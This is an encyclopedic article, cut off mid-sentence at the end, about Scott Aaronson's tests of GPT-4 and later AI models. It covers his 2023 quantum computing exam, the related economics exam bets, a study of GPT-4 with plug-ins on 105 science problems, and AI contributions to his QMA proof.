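# Scott Aaronson's tests of GPT-4 and later AI models on quantum computing and mathematics

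## The 2023 exam: how GPT-4 was tested and where it lost points

Scott Aaronson is a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin and the director of its Quantum Information Center. He works on quantum complexity theory, the study of what quantum computers could and could not do quickly. In *GPT-4 gets a B on my quantum computing final exam!* (April 2023), Aaronson reported how GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, did on his undergraduate exam. He published every question, answer and mark on his blog, Shtetl-Optimized. That summer, Davis and Aaronson (2023) tested the model on 105 new problems in science and mathematics for *Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter Plug-ins*. By September 2025, Aaronson was writing that AI could help a researcher in his own field get unstuck on a proof (quoted in Willison, 2025).

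Aaronson was working for OpenAI, which made GPT-4, when he tested the model, so he was not a detached examiner. He was on leave from Austin for the academic years 2022–23 and 2023–24 to work on the theory of AI safety. He used an old exam because he was not teaching and so had none from after the end of GPT-4's training data, and he did not want to use up questions that he might set to future students.

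### The bet behind the exam

The idea for the test came from a bet about economics. In January 2023 Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, gave OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT the midterm from his autumn 2022 course on labor economics. He had predicted a C-minus, but *ChatGPT Takes My Midterm and Gets a D* reports that it scored 31 out of 100. The result strengthened Caplan's suspicion that AI enthusiasts were showing only the best output. Barnett's *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* quotes Aaronson's reply, which compared GPT to a chess-playing horse that people call unimpressive because it wins only three games in ten.

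Caplan staked $500 on his view in a bet with Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. Under the terms in *AI Bet!* (Caplan, 2023), Barnett would win if, by 30 January 2029, an AI earned an A or A-minus on at least five of Caplan's six latest midterms.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March. Barnett ran it on the same midterm, graded it as harshly as he thought Caplan would, and gave it 66, an A. Caplan then graded a separate run by one of his readers and gave it 73, which would have been the fourth-highest score in the class, three months after the D. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan explained that he would not concede yet because he still saw a 10 to 15 percent chance of winning by luck. He also wondered whether the training data included his earlier post, which contained model answers. Friends told him it did not, but to be surer, he gave GPT-4 an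 exam from a brand-new course. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* reports that it got the top score.

Aaronson replied, half-jokingly, that economics was fine, but suggested "a truly unfakeable test of true intelligence", such as quantum computing.

### Design and grading

Aaronson chose the 2019 final of Introduction to Quantum Information Science, an honors course for advanced undergraduates. A language model trains on much of the public internet, so it may simply recall the answer to a question that has appeared there, a problem AI researchers call contamination. Aaronson checked, and to the best of his knowledge neither the exam nor any discussion of it had been online, though some readers still worried that close variants of the questions might have been.

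He pasted in the problems as LaTeX, a code for typesetting formulas. For circuit diagrams, he used either a LaTeX package or a plain English description. He started a new chat for each of the seven problems and entered its parts in order, so GPT-4's answer to part (a) was still in the chat when it answered part (b). GPT-4 had one attempt at each part. He set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each next word is, to a low 0.2 and capped each response at 1,930 tokens (words or pieces of words). He provided no worked examples or calculator, and he didn't tell GPT-4 to reason step by step, although people already knew that this instruction could improve a model's math scores.

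The students had three hours and four pages of handwritten notes for the exam, and had already done a semester of problem sets, a midterm and a practice final. GPT-4 had presumably trained on other people's quantum computing homework, but it had to write each answer without scratch paper or any way to go back and correct a line. Aaronson guessed that it needed less than ten minutes for the whole exam.

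Justin Yirka, a PhD student who had often been the course's head teaching assistant, graded the answers as he would have graded anyone's. Aaronson added comments and sometimes disagreed. On the true/false questions they graded only the verdict, not the explanation, as they did for students. GPT-4 gained from this rule at least once. One question, on the Bell inequality, was about the best odds two players can achieve in a certain game without quantum help. GPT-4 correctly answered "true" and got the mark, although it then explained the no-cloning theorem, a different result about the impossibility of copying quantum states.

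### The score

GPT-4 scored 69 out of 100. The students averaged 74.4, and the highest student score was 108 out of a possible 120 with extra credit. The average excludes many struggling students who had dropped the course before the final. Aaronson equated the 69 to a B, but noted that he has no formal rule for converting exam scores to letter grades because course grades also depend on other work.

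| Section | GPT-4's points | Regular points available | Extra credit available |
|---|---|---|---|
| True/false | 17 | 20 | 0 |
| Short answers | 9 | 20 | 4 |
| Shor's factoring algorithm | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| Hamiltonians | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| Graph isomorphism | 19 | 18 | 5 |
| Quantum communication | 5 | 10 | 6 |
| k-SUM | 6 | 10 | 5 |
| Total | 69 | 100 | 20 |

These figures differ from Aaronson's blog post in two ways. The post still lists 13 points for the short answers, a subtotal from before he corrected the grading. Its section maxima also add up to 105, because the 15 points for k-SUM (a problem about finding numbers in a list that add up to zero) include five points of extra credit, while the other sections' maxima exclude extra credit. GPT-4 earned 61 of its 69 points on regular questions and eight on extra credit.

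Aaronson first announced a score of 73. Within a day, several readers pointed out that Yirka had given full marks to a wrong answer in problem 2(a), and Aaronson deducted four points. He thought the result was still a B, though no longer a "solid" one, and that losing a few more points could have made it a B-minus.

Aaronson invited readers to run the exam themselves. No one reported a complete rerun in the post's 204 comments, so the score of 69 comes from a single run. It is hard to say how much a second score might have differed, but Barnett's and Caplan's runs of the economics midterm, which had different graders, scored seven points apart.

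### Problem 2: a matrix that cannot exist

The answer that cost GPT-4 those four points shows well how it went wrong, and following it takes only a little quantum mechanics. A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit. Where a bit is either 0 or 1, a qubit can be in a combination of the two, a|0⟩ + b|1⟩, and a measurement then yields 0 with probability |a|² and 1 with probability |b|². A pair of qubits has four possible outcomes, 00, 01, 10 and 11. Problem 2 concerned the state

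(|00⟩ + |01⟩ + |10⟩)/√3

If you measure both qubits in this state, you get 00, 01 or 10, each with probability 1/3, and you never get 11.

Part (a) was to find the density matrix of the second qubit. The two qubits are entangled, so neither has a state a|0⟩ + b|1⟩ of its own. Physicists describe one member of such a pair by a density matrix, a square table of numbers. Its diagonal entries are the probabilities of measuring 0 and 1, so they add up to 1. The other entries show how much of the quantum combination of 0 and 1 remains.

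To find the matrix, sort the three terms by the value of the first qubit. Where the first qubit is 0, the second appears as |0⟩ + |1⟩, with coefficients (1, 1). Where it is 1, the second appears as |0⟩ alone, with coefficients (1, 0). Multiplying each pair of coefficients by itself, entry by entry, produces one matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1) and another with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0). Add the two and divide by 3, and you have the correct answer, shown here beside GPT-4's:

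```
Correct:  1/3 × ( 2  1 )      GPT-4:  1/3 × ( 2  1 )
                ( 1  1 )                    ( 1  2 )
```

Only one entry differs, but it makes GPT-4's answer impossible because the diagonal adds up to 4/3, as if the qubit had a two-thirds chance of being 0 and also a two-thirds chance of being 1. The second qubit is 1 in only one of the three equally likely outcomes (00, 01 and 10), so a quick check would have caught the error.

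GPT-4's first mistake came one step earlier, when it wrote down a matrix for the whole pair that gave probability 1/3 to the outcome 11. It then made a second mistake. One reader worked out that the correct next step from that faulty matrix gives zeros off the diagonal, where GPT-4 had ones. Aaronson gave it one point out of five for knowing what kind of calculation to do.

Part (b) was to calculate the entanglement entropy, which measures how strongly the two qubits are entangled. For two qubits, it ranges from 0 bits (not entangled) to 1 bit (maximally entangled). The entropy is −p log₂ p − q log₂ q, where p and q are the eigenvalues of the density matrix from part (a). An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a vector whose direction it leaves unchanged. For the correct matrix, the eigenvalues are the solutions of λ² − λ + 1/9 = 0, which are 1/2 + √5/6 and 1/2 − √5/6, or about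 0.873 and 0.127. The entropy is therefore about 0.55 bits.

GPT-4 had the right formula but the wrong matrix, and it then misread its own algebra. It reached the equation (λ − 3)(λ − 1) = 0, whose solutions, after division by the 3 in front of the matrix, are 1 and 1/3. But it gave the eigenvalues as 1/3 and 2/3, which add up to 1, as the eigenvalues of any density matrix must. One reader suggested that the impossible matrix may have caused this mistake. The stated eigenvalues lead to an entropy of about 0.92 bits. Yirka gave two points out of five for the method.

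Part (c) was to design a circuit that prepares the same state with probability 3/4. In Yirka's solution, a Hadamard gate puts each of two qubits into an equal superposition of 0 and 1. A Toffoli gate then flips a third qubit if the first two are both 1, and measuring the third qubit rules out that case. GPT-4 wrote down the state that this solution reaches just before the measurement, though one of the gates it named would not have produced it. It then applied one more Hadamard gate, which spoiled the state, and got one point out of five. Aaronson tried other wordings of the question, and one of them produced an answer that was right except for a minor error, but he kept the grade for the first attempt.

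### Problem 3: one wrong remainder

Shor's algorithm is the quantum method for factoring large numbers. If you divide the powers of a number x by N, the number you want to factor, the remainders repeat after some number of steps, called the period. From the period you can often find factors of N. The algorithm uses a quantum computer to find the period quickly. In problem 3, N was 105 and x was 2, which are small enough to find the period by hand.

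GPT-4 correctly found that 48 of the numbers below 105 have no factor in common with 105, and inferred that the period must divide 48. It then tried the divisors in turn. At 12, it wrote that 2¹² leaves a remainder of 16. The remainder is actually 1, because 2¹² is 4,096, which is 39 × 105 + 1, so the period is 12. GPT-4 moved on and settled on 24. That answer was inconsistent even with its own mistake, since if 2¹² left 16, then 2²⁴ would leave 46 rather than 1.

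The next part uses half the period. With the correct period of 12, you take 2⁶ = 64 and find the largest factors that 63 and 65 share with 105. These are 21 and 5, so 105 = 21 × 5. GPT-4 used a period of 24 and a false remainder of 16, so it looked for the largest factors that 15 and 17 share with 105. It correctly calculated these as 15 and 1, but the numbers it started from were wrong, and it received one point out of three. The last part asked for the possible results of a measurement at the end of the algorithm. These are the multiples of 60,000 divided by the period, so the right answer was multiples of 5,000. GPT-4 gave multiples of 2,500, and Yirka awarded all three points because the only error was the wrong period carried over from earlier.

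GPT-4 therefore earned seven of the ten points on Problem 3, even though its final answers to three of the four parts were wrong. Yirka gave it credit for its method, as graders of mathematics exams usually do.

### Strong on concepts, weak on calculation

Aaronson concluded that, across the exam as a whole, GPT-4 did best on the true/false and conceptual questions, where many of his students struggled most. It did worst on calculations, where it often chose the right method but made mistakes carrying it out. He had seen students make almost every one of its mistakes, but he wrote that the pattern of mistakes was "wildly uncommon" among people. He suspected that access to the mathematics program Wolfram Alpha would help, and later that year he reported in *Testing GPT-4 with math plugins* that outside tools did improve its results on calculation-heavy problems.

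The graph isomorphism problem is the best support for his reading. Two networks are isomorphic if relabeling the points of one turns it into the other. Students worked through a tempting quantum algorithm for detecting this, ending with why it does not work. GPT-4 earned 17 of the 18 regular points. It traced a quantum state through a circuit written in code, which Yirka called impressive, and used the result to build the algorithm. It also identified the flaw, which is that being able to draw random samples from a set does not mean being able to prepare a quantum superposition of everything in it. It missed the cause, which is the leftover data that a quantum computer would have to erase along the way. Its arithmetic was shaky even here, and readers noticed that one answer given full credit relied on the claim that a quarter of 2² is a half.

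The rule has exceptions, including two errors of understanding for which GPT-4 got no credit. Its largest single loss was all six points on a proof about communication between two people, Alice and Bob, who each hold a string of n bits. GPT-4 treated learning one bit about the two strings as if it were learning n bits. In the section on Hamiltonians (the matrices that govern how a quantum system changes over time), it falsely claimed that a Hamiltonian of a certain product form can never entangle two qubits, and it got zero out of three. Aaronson's contrast is an impression from grading one exam, and he did not sort the lost points by type.

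A small follow-up experiment also makes it harder to separate understanding from luck. GPT-4 had got three true/false questions wrong, including one on the true statement that only two 2×2 matrices are both unitary (a legitimate operation on quantum states) and stochastic (a legitimate operation on ordinary probabilities). When Aaronson asked again and told it to reason before answering, GPT-4 produced a long derivation that ended in "true". He then changed the statement to say that only *one* such matrix exists, which is false, and GPT-4 went through a similar derivation and again ended in "true". The first derivation also contained an error, since GPT-4 concluded from a² = 0 that a is 0 or 1.

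Three days after the post appeared, at Yirka's suggestion, Aaronson showed GPT-4 its answers to problem 2 with the graders' comments and asked whether it wanted to argue for a higher grade. GPT-4 immediately responded with a request for one more point on each of the first three parts, on the grounds that its approach to the density matrix and the entropy was correct and that it had attempted a circuit with the required elements. Aaronson told a reader that he gets such requests from students all the time and would not give in unless he was in an especially accommodating mood.

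## What the B showed: the objections and the tests on 105 new problems

When a reader asked whether GPT-4 was intelligent, Aaronson answered that if a human had done this, people would call them extremely intelligent in some ways and surprisingly dumb in others. He thought a plain yes or no was about as useful as a ruling on whether the first submarine could swim. Another reader compared the B to a translation program doing as well as a mediocre student in second-semester Russian. Aaronson agreed that GPT-4 was no match for experts, but he was not ashamed to celebrate something so far beyond what had been possible five years earlier.

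Sceptical readers attributed the B mostly to GPT-4 recombining course material from its training data, and otherwise to lenient grading. One of them, Ariel, argued from experience that impressive programs usually turn out to rely on a shallow trick, and expected neural networks to contain even more such tricks than programs that people write. Another, Shion Arita, drew an analogy with evolution. Natural selection produced the intricate structure of living things without any understanding, though people once took that structure as proof of a designer who understood the work. In the same way, a good answer about quantum computing doesn't prove that whatever produced it understands the subject.

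### Familiar questions

Aaronson had checked that the exam was not online, but one reader pointed out that a new exam can contain old questions, and another had downloaded his lecture notes from the web in 2018, well before GPT-4's training ended. A reader called Ose, who claimed to know nothing about quantum computing, took the first ten of the 20 true/false questions and, for each one, found a web page that answered it. Ose would have been more impressed if GPT-4 had needed to combine facts from different places. One question was whether the eigenvalues of a density matrix always lie between 0 and 1. Wikipedia's article gave only the facts that they are never negative and add up to 1, so the reader had to take the small step of inferring the range, but Ose found lecture notes that give it outright.

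Aaronson replied that the idea of contamination becomes blurry at some point. Medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad may have practised so many thousands of problems that none is truly new to them, and nobody disqualifies them for it. The comparison works better for the exam's long problems than for the true/false section, where remembering a fact was enough to earn the mark.

Ariel was almost certain that close matches for the whole exam existed online, except for the part of the graph isomorphism problem about preparing quantum superpositions. GPT-4 did best on that problem, but if memory explained its score, you would expect it to do worst on the least familiar problem. Ariel answered that matching material might still turn up, and that working through a small circuit is a standard exercise in hundreds of lecture notes.

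Aaronson also asked GPT-4 to write its own final exam for the course. He found that several of its questions only required students to repeat the lecture notes, and that none presented a new situation combining two or more concepts, as he likes to do.

A fresh exam would have been a better test. Aaronson suggested giving GPT-4 his December 2023 final before his students saw it and publishing the result after they had taken it. It is unclear whether he did. He was still on leave at OpenAI that December, so he may not have written a final.

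### Notes, time and drafts

Ariel described GPT-4 as working "open book", since a model that large could have memorized a shelf of textbooks, while the students had four pages of notes. Aaronson replied that training on the internet is different from being able to look things up during the exam. If GPT-4 could do that, he argued, it would not make up facts so often. He also thought the students had the advantages of three hours and the chance to go back and correct a line.

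A reader called Schwarzschild did not accept that being unable to erase was a handicap for GPT-4. Schwarzschild argued that producing one token after another is how GPT-4 works, and that a student who stops to revise is thinking, which GPT-4 cannot do. Aaronson answered that telling GPT to reason step by step could greatly improve its math, and that people at OpenAI were already discussing how to raise its exam score to an A, for example by showing it worked examples first. Schwarzschild thought the students should then get examples too. Aaronson replied that they already had, in his lectures, homework and practice exams.

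Based on this exchange, the score of 69 seems to understate what GPT-4 could do, although Aaronson's own small experiment with step-by-step prompting gave mixed results.

### Two errors that cancelled

The graders gave full marks for problem 5(c), which was part of the graph isomorphism problem, and Aaronson wrote "HOLY CRAP, LOOKS CORRECT!" beside it. The question was how likely a certain measurement outcome is in two cases, when the two networks are isomorphic and when they are not. In the second case, you add two perpendicular vectors of length 1, halve the result and square its length. By Pythagoras, the squared length of the sum is 1 + 1 = 2, and halving a vector divides its squared length by four, so the probability is a half. GPT-4 squared the 2 again:

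```
Correct:  ¼ × (1 + 1)  =  ¼ × 2   =  ½
GPT-4:    |½(1 + 1)|²  =  ¼ × 2²  =  ½
```

GPT-4's last step is false, since ¼ × 2² is 1, but it cancelled an earlier error and so gave the right answer. An answer of 1 would have ruined the algorithm, because isomorphic networks also give a probability of 1 and the measurement could not have told the two cases apart. Ariel suspected that GPT-4 already had the answer and had not really calculated it. Students also sometimes fudge a line to reach a result they already know, but a grader who notices usually takes off points.

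Another reader, Alex, who also spotted these errors, thought that GPT-4 had fully solved only a couple of the written questions. He suggested that it might gain more from partial credit than students do, because a student who is stuck or out of time may leave a blank, while GPT-4 always writes something. He proposed copying out its answers by hand and mixing them in with the real exams, so that the grader would not know which exam was GPT-4's. Aaronson's reply dealt only with the density matrix in problem 2. The marks for 5(c) stayed the same, though even a zero there would have left GPT-4 with 64.

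### Four out of 90, and the top score

Steven Landsburg, an economist at the University of Rochester, got a very different result that month. For *GPT-4 Fails Economics* (2023), a reader gave GPT-4 nine questions from recent finals in Landsburg's sophomore-level course, and it scored 4 out of 90. An older version of ChatGPT had scored zero.

In one question, 100 people wait in line each day to buy raspberries at a controlled price, and everyone in the country is identical. The government starts giving free coffee to the people in line. Each cup costs the government $1 but is worth only 75 cents to the person who gets it. What is the social cost? GPT-4 subtracted $75 from $100 and answered $25. Landsburg's answer is $100. Free coffee attracts more people, so the line grows until the extra waiting cancels out the benefit of the coffee. Nobody ends up better off, so the whole $100 is wasted.

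Aaronson pointed out that other economists disputed some of Landsburg's answers, and that Landsburg had not reported how his students did. A reader then found that Landsburg had put the median student score at about 75 percent. Landsburg also corrected an arithmetic mistake in his own answer to a question about a grocery monopoly, and he had left out information that his students were given. The corrections hardly help GPT-4, which had claimed that a monopoly maximizes its profit by setting its price equal to its marginal cost, which is true of a firm under perfect competition but not of a monopoly.

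GPT-4 did far better on the midterm for Bryan Caplan's new course. It got the top score, 74 out of 90, when 50 was enough for an A. The exam asked for short essays, including one on why liberal Californians move to conservative Texas and how Caplan explains it, and another on his argument about unpaid internships. GPT-4 lost several points for hedging where Caplan had a firm view, and readers complained that he was marking it down for disagreeing with his politics.

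The two exams probably tested different skills, since Caplan's questions mostly rewarded stating an argument clearly, while Landsburg's rewarded noticing why the obvious argument fails. Alex Meiburg, one of Aaronson's readers, thought that GPT-4 had rushed to apply introductory economics, as many students would, and he had seen the same habit in mathematics. He asked ChatGPT for all solutions of y = y′x/2. The standard method gives y = Cx², but C can take different values on either side of x = 0, because the curve and its slope are both zero there. Both ChatGPT and Wolfram Alpha missed this.

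### A test designed with a sceptic

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, was often sceptical of OpenAI's claims. He and Aaronson called their study an "adversarial collaboration". They wrote all the problems and answers in advance, which addressed the worry about contamination better than an old exam could. Between 28 June and 2 August 2023, they tested GPT-4 with two plug-ins, Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter, which were outside tools that it could call. Code Interpreter, which OpenAI released during the testing, let GPT-4 write and run Python programs.

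Davis wrote two of the three sets. His "Arbitrary Numerical" problems, such as finding the mass of chlorine gas in a triangular prism at the freezing point of mercury, are tedious but need only fairly elementary science. His "Calculation-Free" problems need general knowledge and some ability to picture a situation. One is whether two people can each live 10 miles from Lake Michigan and 100 miles from each other. They can, because the lake is long, but GPT-4 answered "no" with both plug-ins. Aaronson's "Motivated Numerical" problems are questions somebody might actually wonder about, such as how long you would have before hitting the singularity (about a minute) if you fell into the black hole at the center of the Milky Way.

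| Problem set | Problems | Fully correct with Wolfram Alpha | Fully correct with Code Interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary Numerical | 32 | 6 | 10 |
| Calculation-Free | 53 | 28 | 31 |
| Motivated Numerical | 20 | 13 | 11 |

These counts come from the study's detailed results, though Davis later gave the last figure as 12. The Calculation-Free results are weaker than they look, because many of the questions had only two possible answers. With partial credit, GPT-4 scored 30.7 using Wolfram Alpha and 34.2 using Code Interpreter, while random guessing would have earned about 22.6.

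Davis and Aaronson blamed many of the failures on the "interface" between GPT-4 and its tools. In one problem, GPT-4 called Wolfram Alpha 40 times to find the date of the Hundred Years' War and then gave up, although it can give the date without any plug-in. In another, Wolfram Alpha returned a probability as a fraction with more than 1,500 digits in the numerator and denominator, and GPT-4 never requested a decimal. GPT-4 also did arithmetic itself that it could have passed to a tool, and once treated $1,449.46 as more than $1,823.26.

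Sometimes the tool worked and GPT-4 rejected its answer. Aaronson's favorite of Davis's problems asks for the average wavelength of photons whose energies follow a bell curve centered on 2 electronvolts, with a standard deviation of 0.01 and negative energies excluded. Zero energy is 200 standard deviations from the center, so energies near it are extremely unlikely but still possible. Wavelength is inversely proportional to energy, and it grows so fast near zero energy that the average is infinite. GPT-4 set up the integral correctly and sent it to Wolfram Alpha, which found that it did not converge. GPT-4 treated this as a mistake, apologized, and tried again several times with the same result.

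GPT-4 also did not reliably flag impossible results. Aaronson asked how much time an airliner would save between New York and Tel Aviv if it could fly at its usual speed through a straight tunnel in the earth. The answer is about 50 minutes. With Code Interpreter, GPT-4 concluded that the tunnel was slightly longer than the surface route and attributed this to the earth's bulge at the equator.

Davis and Aaronson warned that their problem sets were too small and haphazard to support any statistics, and that even a perfect score for one plug-in and total failure for the other would not show that the first was better in general. They were confident that the plug-ins helped, but they ran few tests on GPT-4 without them, so this too was a judgment. They put GPT-4 at the level of a middling undergraduate, though, oddly, it solved some problems that strong students would find hard and failed others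 that an average high school student should find easy.

Aaronson and Davis agreed on the results but interpreted them differently. Aaronson said they saw the same glass, but Davis mostly looked at the empty half. Aaronson called GPT-4 an enthusiastic B or B+ student that could solve difficult word problems "maybe a third of the time". He thought this was too unreliable to depend on, but astounding compared with a few years before. With Code Interpreter, GPT-4 solved about a third of Davis's numerical problems. GPT-4 did much better on Aaronson's problems, which suggests that the choice of problems mattered at least as much as the choice of plug-in.

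### The same problems a year later

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a reasoning model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. This allowed the sort of drafting that GPT-4 had lacked in the exam. Davis (2024), in *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems*, reported that it solved 24 of the 32 Arbitrary Numerical problems, 48 of the 53 Calculation-Free problems and 18 of the 20 Motivated Numerical problems. He now compared o1-preview to a strong math or physics major with a calculator and access to Wikipedia.

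Davis's scoring is a little lenient. He describes two errors that are not on his list of wrong answers. On problem 12, o1-preview had a pendulum bob moving down when it should have been moving up, and on problem 20, it was off by one in a question about bank accounts. Counting both would reduce the first score to 22. He also ran only three of the 12 questions on whether a series of cities goes clockwise around the map. He assumed that o1-preview would get the other nine right because it had found a formula that uses latitude and longitude.

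Most of the remaining errors were spatial. Davis had asked what an astronaut on the moon would see during various eclipses. o1-preview was right about an astronaut on the side facing the earth, but it gave the same answers for one on the far side, where the moon blocks the view of the earth. The problems and answers had been online for a year by then. Davis doubted that this made much difference, and the errors support his view, since a model that had memorized the answers should have got the eclipse problems right too.

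All three systems got one of Aaronson's problems wrong, each with a different answer. The problem was to find the score n at which the number of people drops the most from n to n + 1, if IQs follow a bell curve centered on 100 with a standard deviation of 15. The curve falls most steeply one standard deviation above the mean, at 115, so n and n + 1 should lie on either side of that point, and n is about 114.5. GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha answered 100, the top of the curve, where it is flat and the difference is close to zero. With Code Interpreter, GPT-4 answered 85 and 115, but at 85 the curve is rising, so fewer people have IQ n than n + 1. A year later, o1-preview chose only the rising side, where the number of people increases instead of dropping.

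### Where calculation stands now

No one seems to have published results for a 2025 or 2026 model on the 2019 exam or the 105 problems. The answers to both are online, so a high score would be hard to interpret. The nearest current counterpart to Aaronson's exam may be *Physics* (2025), a benchmark of university-level problems that now includes results for 2026 models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gets 91.3 percent of the benchmark's quantum mechanics problems right, and Qwen3.8-27B, which anyone can download, gets 88.2 percent.

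Chandra and colleagues' *TheoPhysEval* (2026) tests models on harder problems that are not online. It consists of 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, which could search the literature and run its own programs, got 49 of the 50 final answers right without human hints, at an average cost of under $3 per problem. The project began much as Aaronson's exam did. Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that the physicist Suvrat Raju gave a model a problem he had solved but never published. It got the answer wrong but did better than he expected, so he and a colleague asked other physicists for their unpublished results. In September 2026, leading models could solve about 60 percent of the problems.

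In 2023, readers caught Aaronson and his teaching assistant giving marks for wrong answers, but the worry now is that grading underrates the models. Sous's *Is Physics Dead?* (2026) describes an audit in which physicists at Yale re-graded leading physics benchmarks and found that faulty evaluations had made models look weaker than they were. Huxiu's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026), a Chinese account of TheoPhysEval, reports that Astra maintained some answers that disagreed with the official solutions, and that several of the project's physicists then found small errors in their own work. The one problem Astra missed was a kind of brain-teaser that required bending the rules a little.

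## AI on Aaronson's own research problems, 2025 and 2026

Aaronson already knew the answers to the exam and to the 105 problems. In September 2025 he described asking GPT-5 Thinking, an OpenAI reasoning model, a question he had not yet answered. Aaronson's *The QMA Singularity* (2025) describes the resulting paper as his first in which a key technical step came from AI. Just over thirteen months later, a startup announced that an AI system had found a complete proof of a conjecture named after him.

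### The missing step in a proof about QMA

QMA is the quantum counterpart of NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers are easy to check. In the usual story, Merlin sends Arthur a quantum state, called a witness, to convince him that the answer to some problem is "yes". Arthur tests the witness on his quantum computer and accepts or rejects it. If the answer is "yes", there is a witness he accepts with probability at least 2/3. If the answer is "no", he accepts any witness with probability at most 1/3. The completeness error is the chance that Arthur rejects the best witness when the answer is "yes".

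Nobody knows whether Arthur can always get this error down to zero. Standard methods make it exponentially small, roughly 2⁻ⁿ for a problem of size n. In June 2025, Stacey Jeffery and Freek Witteveen, a researcher at CWI in Amsterdam, made it doubly exponentially small, which means 2 to the power −2ⁿ. For n = 10, this reduces the error from about one in a thousand to about one in 10³⁰⁸. Their method is "black-box", meaning that it runs Arthur's original test without using any knowledge of how the test works. In August, Aaronson asked Witteveen whether black-box methods could make the error triply exponentially small. About a week later, the two had proved that black-box methods cannot do this.

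In the proof, Arthur has a black box that rotates a qubit by an unknown angle θ. He must accept over a wide range of angles and reject near 180 degrees. For each θ, the highest probability that he accepts any witness is the largest eigenvalue of a matrix E(θ). If the witness has m qubits, the matrix has N = 2ᵐ rows, and its entries are polynomials in cos θ and sin θ of degree at most twice the number of times Arthur uses the box. A tiny completeness error means the largest eigenvalue stays extremely close to 1 over the whole range where Arthur must accept, then drops to 1/3 or less where he must reject. Aaronson and Witteveen had to show a limit on how close to 1 it can stay.

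A low-degree polynomial can't stay almost flat over a long range and then change abruptly. But the largest eigenvalue need not be a polynomial, even when every entry of the matrix is one. For example, the matrix with rows (0, x) and (x, 0) has eigenvalues x and −x, so its largest eigenvalue is |x|, which has a corner at zero.

After five minutes, GPT-5 gave Aaronson a confident answer that he could tell was wrong. He later published his nine prompts. GPT-5's early answers did not depend on N, the size of the matrix. Aaronson explained that this was impossible because Arthur could then do without the witness, which researchers already knew to be false. He then asked for references and objected that they all seemed to be about low-degree rational functions (ratios of polynomials), which the largest eigenvalue is not. GPT-5 first suggested a function that worked after that eighth question, about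 half an hour into the exchange.

```
Tr[(I − E(θ))⁻¹]  =  1/(1 − λ₁) + 1/(1 − λ₂) + … + 1/(1 − λ_N)
```

Here I is the identity matrix, Tr (the trace) is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and λ₁ to λ_N are the eigenvalues of E(θ). An eigenvalue of 1/3 contributes 1.5 to the sum, while an eigenvalue of 0.999999 contributes a million. So the sum is at most 1.5N at a "no" angle and at least 1 divided by the completeness error at a "yes" angle.

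The sum also avoids the corner problem because it treats all the eigenvalues alike, so you can calculate it from the matrix entries without finding any eigenvalue. The standard formula for the inverse of a matrix shows that the sum is a ratio of two polynomials, each of degree at most N times that of the entries. A theorem from 1969 limits how sharply such a ratio can change between one range and another, and the limit is exponential in the degree. Since N is exponential in the number of witness qubits, the error can be doubly exponentially small, but no smaller.

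### Was the suggestion original?

Several of Aaronson's readers recognized the function. Sam Hopkins pointed out that it is a simple case of the Stieltjes transform, a standard tool for studying the eigenvalues of random matrices, and thought it extremely likely that variants appear often in the training data. Sasho Nikolov identified it as the barrier function of Batson, Spielman and Srivastava, who used it for nearly the same purpose, to control how close a matrix's largest eigenvalue gets to 1. Tarun Kathuria argued that the approach is so dominant in random matrix theory that failing to try it first would have counted against GPT-5.

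The prompts show that GPT-5 did not try the construction first, though Aaronson's first two questions were about ordinary rational functions and did not involve a matrix. Aaronson accepted that GPT-5 might have seen the construction before. He himself had not realized that any rational function of suitable degree would capture what he needed to know about the largest eigenvalue, and he would have called a student clever for suggesting the construction.

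Two days after the post, he added that the function "should have" been obvious to him and Witteveen, and would have been if they had known more or asked an expert. He argued that a tool that supplies such insights speeds up discovery itself, not just the typing of papers. He guessed that they would have solved the problem on their own in a week or two.

I find no real conflict here.

The readers were explaining where the function probably came from, which is a separate question from how useful it was to someone who didn't know it, as Aaronson was describing. Hopkins thought it extraordinary that the model had worked out which known idea to apply. But when he used chatbots himself, they tended to give him mathematical arguments with hidden bugs that took a long time to find. Nikolov's few successes had also come when a proof depended on a standard trick he didn't know.

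Another reader, Phillip Harris of the University of Bonn, asked whether GPT-5 was overcomplicating things, and suggested the determinant of I − E(θ), which is the product of all the factors 1 − λ. The determinant worked, and Harris became a coauthor. The revised paper, *Limits to black-box amplification in QMA* (2025), by Aaronson, Harris and Witteveen, uses it, and GPT-5's function now appears only in a note on the use of AI.

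The new argument is short. Call the completeness error δ. At a "yes" angle, one factor is at most δ and the others are at most 1, so the product is at most δ. At the "no" angle, every factor is at least 2/3, so the product is at least (2/3)ᴺ. The determinant is a polynomial in cos θ and sin θ of degree 2tN, where t is the number of times Arthur uses the box, and a textbook theorem limits how fast such a polynomial can grow. The result is

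```
δ  ≥  (2/3)^N × e^(−16utN)
```

where u is the distance between the "yes" range and the "no" angle. Each extra witness qubit doubles N and so squares the bound. Because the determinant is a polynomial and not a ratio, the proof no longer needs the 1969 theorem, and a single "no" angle is enough where the first version needed a whole range of them.

### A conjecture about influential bits

The second case began as a question about query complexity, the number of times an algorithm has to look at its input. Shor's algorithm needs exponentially fewer looks than any classical method to find the period of a repeating string, but hardly any strings repeat. Aaronson and Ambainis wanted to know whether a quantum computer could also need exponentially fewer looks to answer a yes-or-no question about a typical string. Aaronson lectured on the problem in 2008, and the two posed their conjecture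 in 2009.

The conjecture is about polynomials and does not mention quantum computers. Let p be a polynomial of degree d in n bits whose value lies between 0 and 1 for every setting of the bits. The conjecture is that if p has variance at least ε, then some bit has influence at least (ε/d)ᶜ, where c is a fixed constant. The influence of a bit is the squared change in p when that bit is flipped, averaged over all 2ⁿ inputs.

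PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the announcement by the startup Physical Superintelligence, illustrates this with a polynomial of degree 2 in four bits:

```
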